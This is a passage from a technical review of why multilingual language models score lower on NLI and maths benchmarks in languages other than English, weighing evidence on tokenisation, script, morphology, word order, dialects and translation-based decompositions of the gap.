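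The two studies probably disagree because they counted different things. Verma and colleagues kept only units that distinguish between languages, and script is one of the easiest ways to tell Hindi from English. Karne counted every active feature, including any that represent the sentence's meaning. A model could have script-specific units and still represent meaning in much the same way across scripts. In one intervention that fits this explanation, Verma and colleagues replaced the activity of units specific to native-script Hindi with averages from English text, and a small Llama model switched to fluent English.

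Models seem to settle the script of their output late in processing. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) recorded Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity while it processed Hindi prompts in Devanagari. When they copied the activity of just five attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) into runs with romanised prompts, the model replied in Devanagari to all 70 test prompts. They also found that romanised fragments of a word often appeared in the upper layers before the model wrote the word in another script.

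This matters most when a model has to write in the test language, and much less when the answer is a single English label. None of the three studies measured inference accuracy, and no known method converts an overlap of 0.65 into percentage points of XNLI accuracy.

### Training with different vocabularies

Researchers can isolate the effect of a vocabulary by training several models on the same text. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) trained 24 small models, each on English and one other language. They split all the text with the same tokeniser, then controlled which tokens the two languages shared by giving unshared tokens separate IDs in the second language. Each sentence was therefore split into the same pieces in every setting, so fertility stayed fixed.

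They fine-tuned the models on English inference pairs and tested them on XNLI. The table shows accuracy in the second language. "Similar" refers to the half of the shared tokens whose meanings in the two languages are closest, and "dissimilar" refers to the other half.

| Second language | All shared (%) | Similar only (%) | Dissimilar only (%) | None shared (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 42.7 |
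| German | 69.4 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 35.0 |
| Chinese | 63.3 | 60.4 | 55.9 | 36.4 |
| Arabic | 61.3 | 61.1 | 49.4 | 32.9 |
| Turkish | 49.5 | 56.1 | 52.3 | 37.8 |
| Swahili | 48.2 | 49.3 | 43.5 | 33.8 |

English accuracy stayed between 74% and 80% throughout, so the Spanish gap was about 4 points with all tokens shared and 34 with none. A few shared tokens can be enough to connect two languages. Similar tokens make up only about 8% of the Chinese test text, but sharing them raised accuracy from 36.4% to 60.4%. Kallini and colleagues note that in Chinese and Arabic these tokens are often English words mixed into the text.

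The last column is unrealistic, because texts in any two languages share at least some digits, punctuation and names. In the first column, which is the realistic one, script predicts the score poorly. Chinese and Arabic score well above Turkish and Swahili, which both use Latin letters. The 6.6 points that Turkish gained from sharing fewer tokens may not be reliable, because Kallini and colleagues trained one model per setting and their significance tests don't cover variation between training runs. They also cite earlier experiments with bilingual encoders in which sharing tokens made little difference, so the size of the effect seems to depend on the kind of model.

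#### Familiar letters

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested romanisation itself in *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary*. They trained 16 encoders from scratch on four sets of eight languages. Encoders trained on the same set of languages each used a different way of writing the text. One was a cipher that romanised the text and then shifted every letter along the alphabet, by a different distance for each language. With a shift of four, "apple" becomes "ettpi". The cipher keeps the Latin letters but destroys almost all meaningful overlap between words. They then fine-tuned each encoder on inference pairs in the language they were testing.

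| Writing system | Languages in the original training (%) | Other languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Native script | 64.3 | 57.6 |
| Cipher | 63.1 | 60.9 |
| Romanised | 63.5 | 62.3 |

These are XNLI accuracies averaged over the four sets. Romanisation helped only with languages that the encoder had not been trained on before. The cipher accounted for 3.4 of the 4.7 points gained on those languages, so most of the benefit came from familiar letters rather than shared words. Jung and colleagues emphasise longer shared pieces more, which their results for recognising names and parts of speech may support better. Large chat models have been trained on all the scripts in XNLI, so romanising its items should help them much less.

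#### Equal token counts

Lee and colleagues tested whether a fairer tokeniser narrows the gap. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the same 100 million sentences in 11 languages, changing only how the model split the text. Parity-aware encoding chooses each merge to reduce the token count of the language that currently has the highest. MYTE gives short codes to meaningful parts of words, and the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) groups bytes as it reads. Parity is averaged over the ten languages other than English.

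| Method | Parity | English (%) | Vietnamese (%) | Thai (%) | Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 1.73 | 49.3 | 43.1 | 36.4 | 33.5 |
| Parity-aware encoding | 1.24 | 47.9 | 43.1 | 36.8 | 33.9 |
| MYTE | 1.23 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 34.0 |
| BLT | 2.87 | 42.1 | 34.3 | 34.8 | 34.0 |

In the group of scripts that includes Thai and Burmese, parity-aware encoding lowered parity from 2.18 to 1.22, but Thai accuracy rose by less than half a point. The Thai gap narrowed from 12.9 to 11.1 points, mainly because the English score fell. MYTE has almost the same parity and did clearly better in Thai, which suggests that where a tokeniser splits text may matter more than how often it does so.

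MYTE's advantage came with far more computation on the same sentences, because it turned the training text into 269 billion tokens, compared with 72 billion for byte-pair encoding. Lee and colleagues say that training on equal numbers of tokens led to the same conclusions. MYTE was also no better than guessing on a story-completion test, where byte-pair encoding scored 57.2%.

The Chinese scores are all at chance, and three of the four Thai scores are close to it. Only about 0.6% of the training sentences were Thai, so the models could hardly do the task in Thai with any tokeniser. This floor effect makes the experiment a weak test of whether equal token counts would help a more capable model.

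Applying any of these results to current chat models is risky, because Kallini and colleagues' models have 85 million parameters, not counting the token lists, and none of the models in the three training studies is instruction-tuned. Larger models are trained on far more text, from which they can learn how small pieces combine, and GPT-5.2's results on phonetic spelling suggest that it can combine them well in English. Fragmentation therefore probably does less harm in larger models for languages with plenty of training text. The harm may remain substantial in languages such as Amharic or Burmese, where even large models are trained on relatively little text.

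## Morphology, word order and dialect

In some languages, a single short suffix decides the label of an inference pair. Turkish usually negates a verb inside the word:

| Turkish | Word by word | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ayşe geldi. | Ayşe come-PAST | Ayşe came. |
| Ayşe gelmedi. | Ayşe come-NOT-PAST | Ayşe did not come. |

A Turkish premise and hypothesis that differ only in *geldi* ("came") and *gelmedi* ("did not come") contradict each other. The negation is carried by *-me-*, between the stem and the past ending. A tokeniser might split *gelmedi* into *gel* and *medi*, which keeps *-me-* whole within a common piece, or into *gelm* and *edi*, which divides it between two pieces.

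Models seem to represent negation in a similar way across languages. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) extracted the pattern of internal activity that separates negated from plain sentences in one language, and used it to add or remove negation in others. This worked in six open models. But the study's four main languages, English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, mostly use separate words for "not", which are easier to spot than a suffix.

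Turkish also marks who did what with case endings, so the nouns can change places:

| Turkish | Word by word | English |
|---|---|---|
| Doktor avukatı gördü. | doctor lawyer-OBJECT saw | The doctor saw the lawyer. |
| Avukatı doktor gördü. | lawyer-OBJECT doctor saw | The doctor saw the lawyer. |
| Avukat doktoru gördü. | lawyer doctor-OBJECT saw | The lawyer saw the doctor. |

If the top sentence is the premise, it entails the middle one but is neutral towards the bottom one, since the lawyer may not have noticed the doctor. A model that always takes the first noun as the subject would get the entailment wrong.

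Grammar can also change an item during translation, even when the translator makes no mistake. "Ayşe came" doesn't indicate how the speaker knows. A Turkish translator normally has to choose between *geldi*, which presents the event as known directly, and *gelmiş*, which presents it as heard about or inferred. If the hypothesis is "The speaker saw Ayşe arrive", the English pair is neutral, but many Turkish readers would probably call the pair with *gelmiş* a contradiction. A benchmark that copies the English label then marks a model wrong for understanding the Turkish ending.

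### Is complex morphology harder to learn?

Turkish is an agglutinative language, which means it builds words by chaining pieces that have roughly one meaning each. *Arabaları*, for example, consists of *araba* (car), *-lar* (plural) and *-ı* (object). In a fusional language such as Spanish, one ending often combines several meanings. The *-ó* in *habló* ("he or she spoke") marks person, number and past tense. Agglutination produces many long and rare word forms, which could make such languages harder for a model.

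Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, found that models do better in fusional languages. They combined published scores for several multilingual models on benchmarks including XNLI, and found that morphological type predicted the scores even after controlling for language family, model and task. It also predicted perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, in small models each trained on one language.

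They then tested three explanations. The first was that tokenisers split agglutinative words in the wrong places, but the tokenisers split words at the boundary they checked more often in agglutinative languages (66%) than in fusional ones (53%). The second was that agglutinative languages need more tokens or use their tokens less evenly. Texts in these languages were only 3.5% longer in tokens, and neither length nor evenness accounted for most of the gap.

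The third explanation was training data. Arnett and Bergen used the byte premium, the number of bytes a text needs in one language divided by the number needed for the same content in English. With a premium of 3, ten megabytes of text hold about a third as much content as ten megabytes of English. In models whose training data had been scaled to correct for this, average perplexity did not differ significantly between agglutinative languages (143.6) and fusional ones (132.6). Arnett and Bergen conclude that no language is harder to learn because of its morphology.

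The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The two averages still differ in the expected direction, and a non-significant result doesn't show that there is no difference. The printed result also contains an error, because a t statistic of 1.18 would give a p-value of about 0.24, not the reported 0.077. Neither value is significant, but 0.077 is much closer to the threshold. The scaled models were compared only on perplexity, so it is unknown whether scaling would also remove the difference on XNLI.

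Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, object to the comparison because the scaled models also had different tokenisers, larger vocabularies and a different selection of languages, any of which could have narrowed the gap. Only three languages appear in all three of Arnett and Bergen's tests. A fairer experiment would train two models for each language with the same tokeniser and design, one on a fixed number of bytes and the other on the scaled amount.

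Perplexity is also hard to compare between languages. Poelman and colleagues give the example of the Spanish *Sabe jugar al ajedrez*, which could be translated as "Do you know how to play chess" or "Can you play chess". A Spanish model could look better than an English one with the first translation and worse with the second. XNLI accuracy avoids this problem but introduces the translation and labelling errors described earlier.

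They also question the test of word boundaries, which checked only one boundary per word, usually the one after the stem. Splitting *arabaları* into *araba* and *ları* counts as fully correct, even though *ları* contains two suffixes. When Poelman and colleagues checked the other boundaries too, tokenisers missed those between suffixes more often than those after the stem in almost every language. In Hungarian words with at least three parts, tokenisers split 71% of the boundaries after the stem but only 44% of those between suffixes. This could matter for a suffix like *-me-*, which is directly followed by another suffix.

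Poelman and colleagues suggest that agglutinative languages are harder because more tokens can plausibly follow any given token within a word. Their measure of this variety was 2.1 for English and between 6.3 and 7.1 for Estonian, Hungarian and Finnish. They did not test whether this measure predicts model performance, and Lithuanian, which is fusional, scored almost the same as Estonian.

The dispute remains open, though researchers have begun to use the byte premium as a practical correction. *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?* (2026) uses it to scale training data for 18 languages, because enough parallel training text is hard to obtain.

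Recent results on grammar suggest that the amount of data matters a great deal. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* compares pairs of sentences in 101 languages that differ in one inflection, such as "Many details remain" and "Many details remains". A model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so chance is 50%. These are the scores of Gemma 4 31B, a Google model from 2026:

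| Amount of web text | Languages | Before instruction tuning (%) | After instruction tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 7 | 98.9 | 91.8 |
| High | 38 | 97.8 | 87.0 |
| Medium | 20 | 88.2 | 77.0 |
| Low or none | 36 | 68.6 | 61.1 |

The 38 languages in the second row include Turkish, Dutch and Portuguese. Before instruction tuning, their scores had a standard deviation of only 2 points, so with enough text the model learned agreement well in languages of quite different types. But a ceiling effect may hide some differences, and agreement is only a small part of morphology.

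The drop after instruction tuning matters for NLI because the tuned models are the ones people prompt. Part of it may come from the test format, since the researchers placed the sentences inside each tuned model's chat template. In the languages with the most text, Gemma 4 lost 8% of the items it had got right before tuning, compared with 25% in the languages with the least. Tuning could therefore widen the gap between two languages even if the original model handled both grammars well.

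### Changing only the word order

Real languages differ in many ways at once, so some researchers have invented languages that differ in only one. Their experiments used small encoders and are now mainly of historical interest, but they isolate word order better than comparing English with Hindi or Turkish does.

In *When is BERT Multilingual?*, Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan (2021) made altered versions of English, French, Arabic and Hindi. For each version, they trained an encoder on the original and altered languages together, fine-tuned it on inference pairs in the original language, and tested it on altered XNLI pairs. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the same encoder on altered pairs. The table shows averages across the four languages, with the comparison accuracies calculated from the reported losses.

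| Alteration | "Sara ate apples" becomes | Fine-tuned on original (%) | Fine-tuned on altered (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New script | ♠ ♥ ♦ | 69.3 | 70.3 | 1.0 |
| Another language's word order | Sara apples ate | 67.8 | 68.7 | 0.9 |
| Random order | ate Sara apples | 62.6 | 66.2 | 3.6 |
| Reversed order | apples ate Sara | 58.4 | 68.6 | 10.2 |

Reversing the words in every sentence hurt transfer far more than rearranging them to follow the order of another real language. But the rearrangement was fairly mild. English sentences took French word order, which is already similar, and sentences in the other three languages took English order. No version tested how well English training transfers to a language that puts the verb last.

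Combining alterations reduced transfer by much more than the sum of their separate effects. For English, changing the script alone lowered transfer by about 2 points and reversing the word order alone lowered it by about 3, but doing both lowered it by 19. This is likely because the encoder matches words across two languages using features they share, and either shared words or shared word order can be enough. Deshpande and colleagues found that closer alignment between matching tokens inside the encoder correlated with better transfer on XNLI (a rank correlation of 0.94).

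This may also explain an older result. K, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that random word order harmed transfer on NLI, while removing shared vocabulary made little difference. Most of their language pairs had similar word order, so the encoder could probably do without shared words. Philippy, Guo and Haddadan (2023), who review the experiment in *Towards a Common Understanding of Contributing Factors for Cross-Lingual Transfer*, warn that random and reversed sentences may exaggerate the importance of word order, because no natural language differs from another in that way.

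### Shuffled sentences

Other experiments suggest that models hardly need word order to label many inference pairs. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) shuffled both sentences in each pair so that no word kept its place. One hypothesis, "There are boats close to bars and restaurants", became "bars restaurants are There and to close boats". RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, still labelled the pair as entailment.

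Sinha and colleagues made 100 shuffled versions of each MultiNLI pair. The model gave the original label to at least one version of 98.7% of the pairs, compared with 90.6% accuracy on unshuffled text. The 98.7% means little by itself, because random guessing would almost certainly produce the original label at least once in 100 attempts. Sinha and colleagues reply that the model wasn't guessing, because it was usually confident in these answers.

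The average result is more informative. For pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly in normal order, it labelled 70.7% of the shuffled versions correctly. For pairs it had got wrong in normal order but right in at least one shuffled version, the figure was 38.3%. Together, these give an accuracy of about 67% on shuffled text, which is around 23 points lower than on normal text but still twice the rate expected by chance. Results in Chinese were similar, with accuracy of about 64% on shuffled pairs and 78.4% on normal ones.

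Two NLI experts labelled 200 of the shuffled pairs and got 58% and 38% right. Sinha and colleagues had chosen only shuffled pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly, so comparing the experts with the model is unfair to the experts. Still, the model was clearly using clues that people find hard to use. Shuffling preserves words such as "not", for example, and the word overlap between the two sentences.

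Researchers can train models to be less indifferent to word order. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, trained models to label shuffled text as invalid, which made them much more sensitive to order. Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to make low-confidence predictions on shuffled pairs, and its accuracy on normal pairs stayed at about 91%. The original model had apparently learned to ignore much of the word order because the training pairs seldom required it.

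Instruction-tuned models can use word order when the label depends on it, as GPT-4 did on the rearranged HANS pairs in Yuan and colleagues' tests. Those pairs are in English and were written to make order matter, so the result doesn't show how much these models rely on word order in ordinary XNLI items.

If a model can label most pairs without word order, an unfamiliar order should not lower its score much when it reads them, so a correlation between word order and the gap must have another cause, at least for those pairs. Order could have mattered earlier, when the model was learning which words correspond between languages, as Deshpande and colleagues' results suggest. In support of this, their random-order encoder, fine-tuned on shuffled pairs, scored 66.2% on other shuffled pairs, only about 4 points below the version that kept normal order in a new script.

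A tester could shuffle the words within the same XNLI items in English and Turkish and compare how much a current model's accuracy drops in each language. The Turkish words would keep their case endings, so a careful reader could still tell who did what to whom. If shuffling hardly changed either score, the difference in word order would be a poor explanation for the gap between the languages on those items.

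### Dialects as a near-control

A dialect usually shares its script, most of its grammar and much of its vocabulary with the standard language, so if a model does worse on the dialect, the general type of the language can't be the reason. This makes dialects a useful but imperfect control for language type.

*Lost in Variation?* (Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri, 2025) introduces XNLIvar, a test in Basque dialects and regional varieties of Spanish. Twelve native speakers rewrote the 621 native Basque items from Heredia and colleagues' set in Basque dialects. For Spanish, Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated the Basque items, the team reviewed the translations, and six speakers adapted them to varieties from Cuba, Ecuador, Uruguay, Andalusia and Tenerife.

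Some of the 621 items have more than one dialect version, so the fairest comparison uses one version of each. XLM-R was trained on inference pairs translated into the test language, and the two instruction-tuned models were prompted.

| Model | Language | Standard (%) | Dialect (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Basque | 68.3 | 60.4 | 7.9 |
| XLM-R | Basque | 75.6 | 71.8 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Spanish | 77.3 | 77.1 | 0.2 |
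| XLM-R | Spanish | 74.6 | 73.0 | 1.6 |

Gemma lost more from standard Basque to dialect than from standard Spanish to standard Basque. With the same prompt, it scored 73.4% on the standard Spanish version, 5.2 points above standard Basque. Translation may have lowered the Spanish score, so the true difference between the languages could be larger. The dialect result still shows that a model can lose several points without a change of script or a shift from a fusional to an agglutinative language. Unfamiliar word forms are a plausible cause, since models see far less dialect than standard text. Consistent with this, *BERnaT* (2025) found that adding dialectal, historical and informal text to the training data of Basque encoders improved results across task types.

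Bengoetxea and colleagues report that all four losses are highly significant (p < 0.001). This can't be right for Llama in Spanish, where the loss amounts to a single item. They used a chi-square test of independence, which may have tested whether items answered correctly in one version tended to be correct in the other. They almost certainly did, but that doesn't show which version is harder. Gemma's loss in Basque is about 2.9 standard errors even with the ordinary unpaired formula, which is large enough to be convincing. XLM-R's Basque loss is only about 1.5 standard errors, so assessing it requires the paired counts and McNemar's test.

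The rewritten items differ from the originals in more than dialect. Speakers were told to write informally and spell words as they pronounced them. One Basque speaker also used forms that mark the gender of the person addressed. In these forms, "I have seen it" is *ikusi diat* to a man and *ikusi dinat* to a woman. If the hypothesis were "The speaker is talking to a woman", using one of these forms would change the label from neutral to contradiction or entailment.

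Spelling seems to account for much of the difficulty in Spanish. XLM-R scored 85% and 82% on the items from Ecuador and Uruguay, where the speakers mostly replaced words and kept the standard spelling. It scored 62% on the Tenerife version, which respells words to match pronunciation. Each speaker adapted different sentences, though, so some of the difference may come from the items. Word overlap is a less likely cause, because the average distance between premise and hypothesis stayed about the same in the dialect versions.

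#### A parallel Basque version

The Western and Central items in the 2025 data were also different sentences, so their scores were hard to compare. XLM-R scored higher on Western than on Central items when trained on English pairs (71.3% against 67.2%), but slightly lower when trained on Basque pairs. *A Catalog of Basque Dialectal Resources* (Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri, 2026) solves this problem with Parallel XNLIvar, which contains about 5,000 XNLI test items in three dialects, each adapted by one native speaker.

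Each version's distance from standard Basque is the number of letters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. The average is 15.6 for Western, 24.7 for Central and 29.4 for Navarrese-Lapurdian. The Central result is surprising because standard Basque is based mainly on the Central dialects, and in the 2025 set the Western items were furthest from the standard.

This is probably because the person who adapted the Central version often changed the word order, while the Western adapter mostly kept it. The distance measure is very sensitive to word order. Respelling *Teknikaria ez da oraindino etorri* ("The technician hasn't come yet") as *Teknikarixa ez dau oraindiño etorri* takes three edits. Moving *etorri* to the front would take up to 14, even though the words would stay the same and Basque word order is quite flexible.

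Because one person adapted the sentences for each dialect, a difference in scores could come from the dialect or from that person's habits. A tester could still use the reordered Central sentences by picking those in which little besides the order changed, confirming the labels with Basque speakers, and running an instruction-tuned model on the original and reordered versions. Unlike shuffled English, these are sentences that someone might write.

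### Why a regression cannot separate the causes

XNLI's 15 languages are too few for a regression to reliably divide the gap among script, morphology, word order and training data. With English as the reference, there are only 14 gaps to explain, and fitting four features and a constant leaves nine degrees of freedom.

The larger problem is that these features are correlated across languages. In Upadhyay and Upadhya's test on the original XNLI, the gap was about 8 points larger in Hindi than in French. Hindi has a different script, usually puts the verb last and has less training text. A regression could attribute the extra 8 points to any one of these differences, or divide the points among them in any proportion, and fit the two languages equally well.

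Adding languages to a benchmark helps separate the effects of linguistic features only if the languages combine those features in different ways. In XNLI, only Turkish and Swahili are strongly agglutinative, so any estimate of the effect of agglutination depends on those two. Only Turkish, Hindi and Urdu normally put the verb last. A large gap in Swahili could be due equally to its morphology or to its small amount of training text.

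A standard formula shows how much precision this costs. If the other features predict a share R² of the variation in one feature, the variance of that feature's estimated effect grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − R²).

If the other features predict a feature with R² = 0.8, the variance of its estimated effect is five times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated with it, and the margin of error is more than twice as large. If they predict it perfectly, the regression can't estimate its effect at all.

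Philippy and colleagues compare three regression studies that tried to predict how well models transfer to other languages. Two found that shared vocabulary mattered less for NLI than for tasks such as labelling parts of speech, and one found the opposite. Philippy and colleagues suspect that the type of statistical model is partly responsible for the disagreement. They also point out that in some earlier studies, languages that shared more vocabulary tended to have similar word order.

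Testing 100 models on XNLI would produce 1,400 gaps from the same 14 languages. This would make the average gap for Turkish more precise without showing which property of Turkish caused it. A larger sample of languages can have the same problem. All the fusional languages in Arnett and Bergen's 22-language sample are Indo-European, so the sample can't separate the effect of fusional grammar from the effect of belonging to that family.

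Finnish and Hungarian versions of XNLI would be more useful than testing many more models. Both languages are agglutinative and use Latin letters, like Swahili, but have far more text available. If a model had small gaps in both, agglutination alone would be unlikely to explain its large gap in Swahili.

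## Separating understanding from reasoning

To find out whether a model misunderstood a Swahili sentence pair or reasoned about it incorrectly, researchers change the text it is given and measure how much its score improves. In the translate-test method, the items are machine-translated into English first. Adelani and colleagues tried this on AfriXNLI with NLLB-200, an open translation system from Meta. The table shows averages over 16 African languages, using each model's best prompt template.

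| Model | Original languages (%) | Translated into English (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R | 43.4 | 57.0 | +13.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 42.8 | 49.0 | +6.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.0 | 42.8 | +4.8 |
| AfroXLMR-76L, fine-tuned | 65.7 | 63.6 | −2.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.4 | 49.9 | −9.5 |
| GPT-4o | 64.3 | 52.1 | −12.2 |

Cohere's Command-R could evidently judge many pairs in English translation that it got wrong in the original languages. Adelani and colleagues attribute such gains to mostly English training. Gemini and GPT-4o, at the bottom of the table, probably lost accuracy because NLLB-200's translations left out information that the models could have taken from the Hausa or Zulu text. Their losses don't show that they reason worse in English, since both score above 88% on the English originals.

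Translate-test therefore compares a model's understanding of the text with an outside translator's, including the translator's errors. A gain suggests that the model was losing at least that many points by working from the original language, but a loss is only weak evidence about its reasoning. A small gain is also ambiguous, because a model may do poorly in any language. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, scored only 57.3% on the English originals, so a perfect translation could not have helped it much.

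Translation errors may not explain the whole loss either. On French items, AfroXLMR-76L scored 83.3% without translation and 83.0% with it, so the translations seem to have kept most of the information it uses. GPT-4o's score fell from 82.3% to 73.8% on the same translations. GPT-4o may be more sensitive to small changes in meaning that a fine-tuned encoder has learned to ignore, or the prompt may have worked badly with the translated pairs.

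The method can also check the test itself. In Lingala, where the scores looked suspicious, all five models with published results by language still scored 31% to 33% after translation. Yet GPT-4o scored 54.4% on knowledge questions that the same program had translated from Lingala. Poor reading of Lingala therefore can't be the main problem with the inference items, and mismatched labels are a more likely explanation.

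### Self-translation

An outside translator may know a language better than the model does, so a gain from translate-test can't show what the model itself could do. *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2023) removed this advantage by having each model translate the items itself. The model was given four example translations, translated the premise and hypothesis separately, and then labeled its own English version.

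They tested base models, which have no instruction tuning. XGLM is a multilingual model, while LLaMA was trained mainly on English. These are average XNLI scores for the 14 languages other than English, with the English score for comparison:

| Model | Direct (%) | Self-translated (%) | Translated by NLLB-200 (%) | English original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM 7.5B | 44.0 | 48.9 | 50.7 | 53.9 |
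| LLaMA 7B | 37.1 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 51.1 |
| LLaMA 30B | 37.0 | 43.5 | 46.1 | 47.9 |

XGLM's gap of 9.9 points divides into three parts. Using XGLM's own translation recovers 4.9 points, although it gives the model no new information. Using NLLB-200's translation instead recovers another 1.8, presumably because of words or grammar that XGLM hasn't learned. The last 3.2 points are the difference between twice-translated text and the English original, so they include the damage from both rounds of translation.

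Etxaniz and colleagues conclude that models can't use their full abilities when prompted in other languages. The first part of the gap supports this, but it is probably too large. They used Google Translate to translate the prompt template into each language for direct answers, but kept the template in English for self-translated items. When answering directly in Arabic, all four sizes of XGLM scored between 33.4% and 33.7%, which is what guessing would give. The largest scored 47.0% on its own translations, so it could read some Arabic. A clumsy Arabic template is a more likely cause of the chance-level scores, and Chinese shows nearly the same pattern. Without these two languages, XGLM's average gain from self-translation falls from 4.9 to 3.5 points.

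The gain was also small in languages the model handled less well. In Swahili, XGLM's own translation recovered 1.5 of 8.1 points. Self-translation requires the model to understand the original text, so it mainly reveals knowledge that the model has but fails to use.

These models are old and their scores are low, but the method has become more relevant because many current models translate questions into English unprompted when they reason.

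### A translation inside the reasoning

The open models that Kang and colleagues tested reasoned mostly in English, whatever the language of the question. The researchers therefore divided the gap across three stages: understanding (putting the question into English), reasoning, and generation (writing the reply in the original language).

Misunderstanding a problem can spoil an otherwise correct calculation. In one Korean problem, a candle gets 2 centimetres shorter every hour, and the task is to find how much it shrinks between 1 and 5 p.m. Qwen3-1.7B, a small Chinese model, misread the rate as 2 centimetres every minute. It correctly multiplied 2 by 240 minutes and got 480 centimetres, but the right answer is 8.

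To remove such mistakes, Kang and colleagues wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning themselves, using "I understand the question as:" followed by the dataset's English version of the question, and let the model continue. The original question remained in the prompt. To remove mistakes in the last stage, they took the answer from the reasoning instead of the final reply.

These are the scores of Qwen3-4B on 125 easy mathematics problems in Swahili, averaged over three runs:

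| | Answer from the reply (%) | Answer from the reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No translation | 29.3 | 31.7 |
| English translation supplied | 88.0 | 90.1 |

Kang and colleagues measure the gap from the model's best language, which here is English at 96.5%. The Swahili gap is therefore 96.5 − 29.3 = 67.2 points. The value of the translation depends slightly on where the answer comes from, so they average its effect over both columns. This is a Shapley decomposition, a method of dividing a total among causes that act together:

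understanding = [(88.0 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 31.7)] / 2 = 58.6

generation = [(31.7 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 88.0)] / 2 = 2.3

reasoning = 67.2 − 58.6 − 2.3 = 6.4

By this calculation, understanding accounts for 87% of the gap, reasoning for 10% and writing the reply for 3%. The figures are rounded after the calculation.

Averaging matters more when the two changes affect each other. For Qwen3-1.7B, taking the answer from the reasoning added 1.1 points without a translation but 11.8 with one. When a model misreads the question, its reasoning rarely contains a correct answer to recover.

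The same calculation for the other models shows how much the division varies. All the figures are for the easy problems in Swahili.

| Model | Gap | Understanding | Generation | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 82.9 | 65.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.2 | 58.6 | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.0 | 32.0 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.9 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 17.3 | 9.6 | 0.8 | 6.9 |

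Understanding accounts for the largest part of the gap for every model, but only a little over half for GPT OSS 20B. Kang and colleagues combine the languages into one figure per benchmark, giving more weight to those with larger gaps. This is reasonable for describing the total gap, but a few languages dominate the result. For Qwen3-4B on the easy problems, Swahili and Telugu contribute 61% of the summed gaps of all nine languages.

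The main result, that understanding accounts for the largest part of the gap, held with three other wordings of the inserted sentence. Across ten languages and five models, a model's accuracy in a language, relative to its best language, correlated very strongly (0.95) with how well it translated that language into English. This fits the explanation, although more training text in a language would probably improve both translation and mathematics.

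### What the translation changes

The experiment shows convincingly that Qwen3-4B can solve most of these problems in English. It is weaker evidence that the model failed to understand the Swahili, because the translation moves the whole problem into English. Suppose a model understood every Swahili sentence but had trouble drawing conclusions from Swahili text. Translating the problem into English would remove that trouble, and the calculation would attribute the gain to better understanding.

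Kang and colleagues reasonably reply that their own models do nearly all their reasoning in English, so there is little Swahili reasoning to go wrong. Results on harder problems support this. Any weakness in reasoning that remained after the translation should lower scores more on problems that need more reasoning, but for Qwen3-4B in Swahili, the reasoning part shrank from 6.4 points on easy problems to 5.9 on medium ones and 3.2 on competition problems. As Kang and colleagues acknowledge, their reply only applies to models that switch to English. If a model reasoned entirely in Swahili, it could have a serious weakness in reasoning that would be counted as misunderstanding in this experiment.

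#### Faults in the questions

For the easy problems, the experiment's English text is the original question rather than a translation, because these problems come from MGSM, whose questions were first written in English. The English text can therefore also correct errors in the Swahili version, and the experiment again counts the resulting gain as better understanding.

A second experiment gives an idea of how much this matters. Kang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate the questions into English and inserted those translations instead. Because GPT-4.1 worked from the Swahili text, its translations would usually have kept any errors in that text.

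| Language | No translation (%) | Translation by GPT-4.1 (%) | English original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 29.3 | 85.3 | 88.0 |
| Telugu | 69.9 | 80.5 | 87.7 |
| Bengali | 83.2 | 90.4 | 94.4 |

In Swahili, the fresh translation recovers nearly as much as the original English, so faulty questions explain very little of the 58.6 points. In Telugu, about 40% of the gain disappears. GPT-4.1's mistakes could explain some of that loss, but an understanding share based on the original English is probably too high for Telugu.

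#### What the remainder contains

The reasoning part is the gap that remains after making both changes, and no one measured it directly. The understanding and generation parts add up to the total improvement from those changes, as long as neither is negative. In Swahili, the remaining gap is 96.5 − 90.1 = 6.4 points, or about eight problems out of 125. It includes anything else that keeps the Swahili score below the English one, such as chance differences between runs or confusion from having the question in two languages.

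The Swahili remainder also depends on which English score it is measured against. Kang and colleagues inserted the English sentence in the English runs too, where it repeats the question, and the score dropped from 96.5% to 95.2%. Measured from 95.2%, the remainder is 5.1 points.

The "reasoning" label can be misleading, as the German results show. Qwen3-4B scored 88.0% in German, 8.5 points below English, and inserting the English translation raised this by only 1.6 points. The formula attributes about 6.7 points to reasoning, slightly more than in Swahili. But the model reasons mostly in English even when the question is in German, so it is hard to see why its reasoning would be so much worse. Faulty questions could plausibly explain the gap instead, since Peter and colleagues found several in the German version of MGSM. Inserting the correct English leaves the faulty German in the prompt,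 and the model may follow either version.

#### Detecting a misunderstanding

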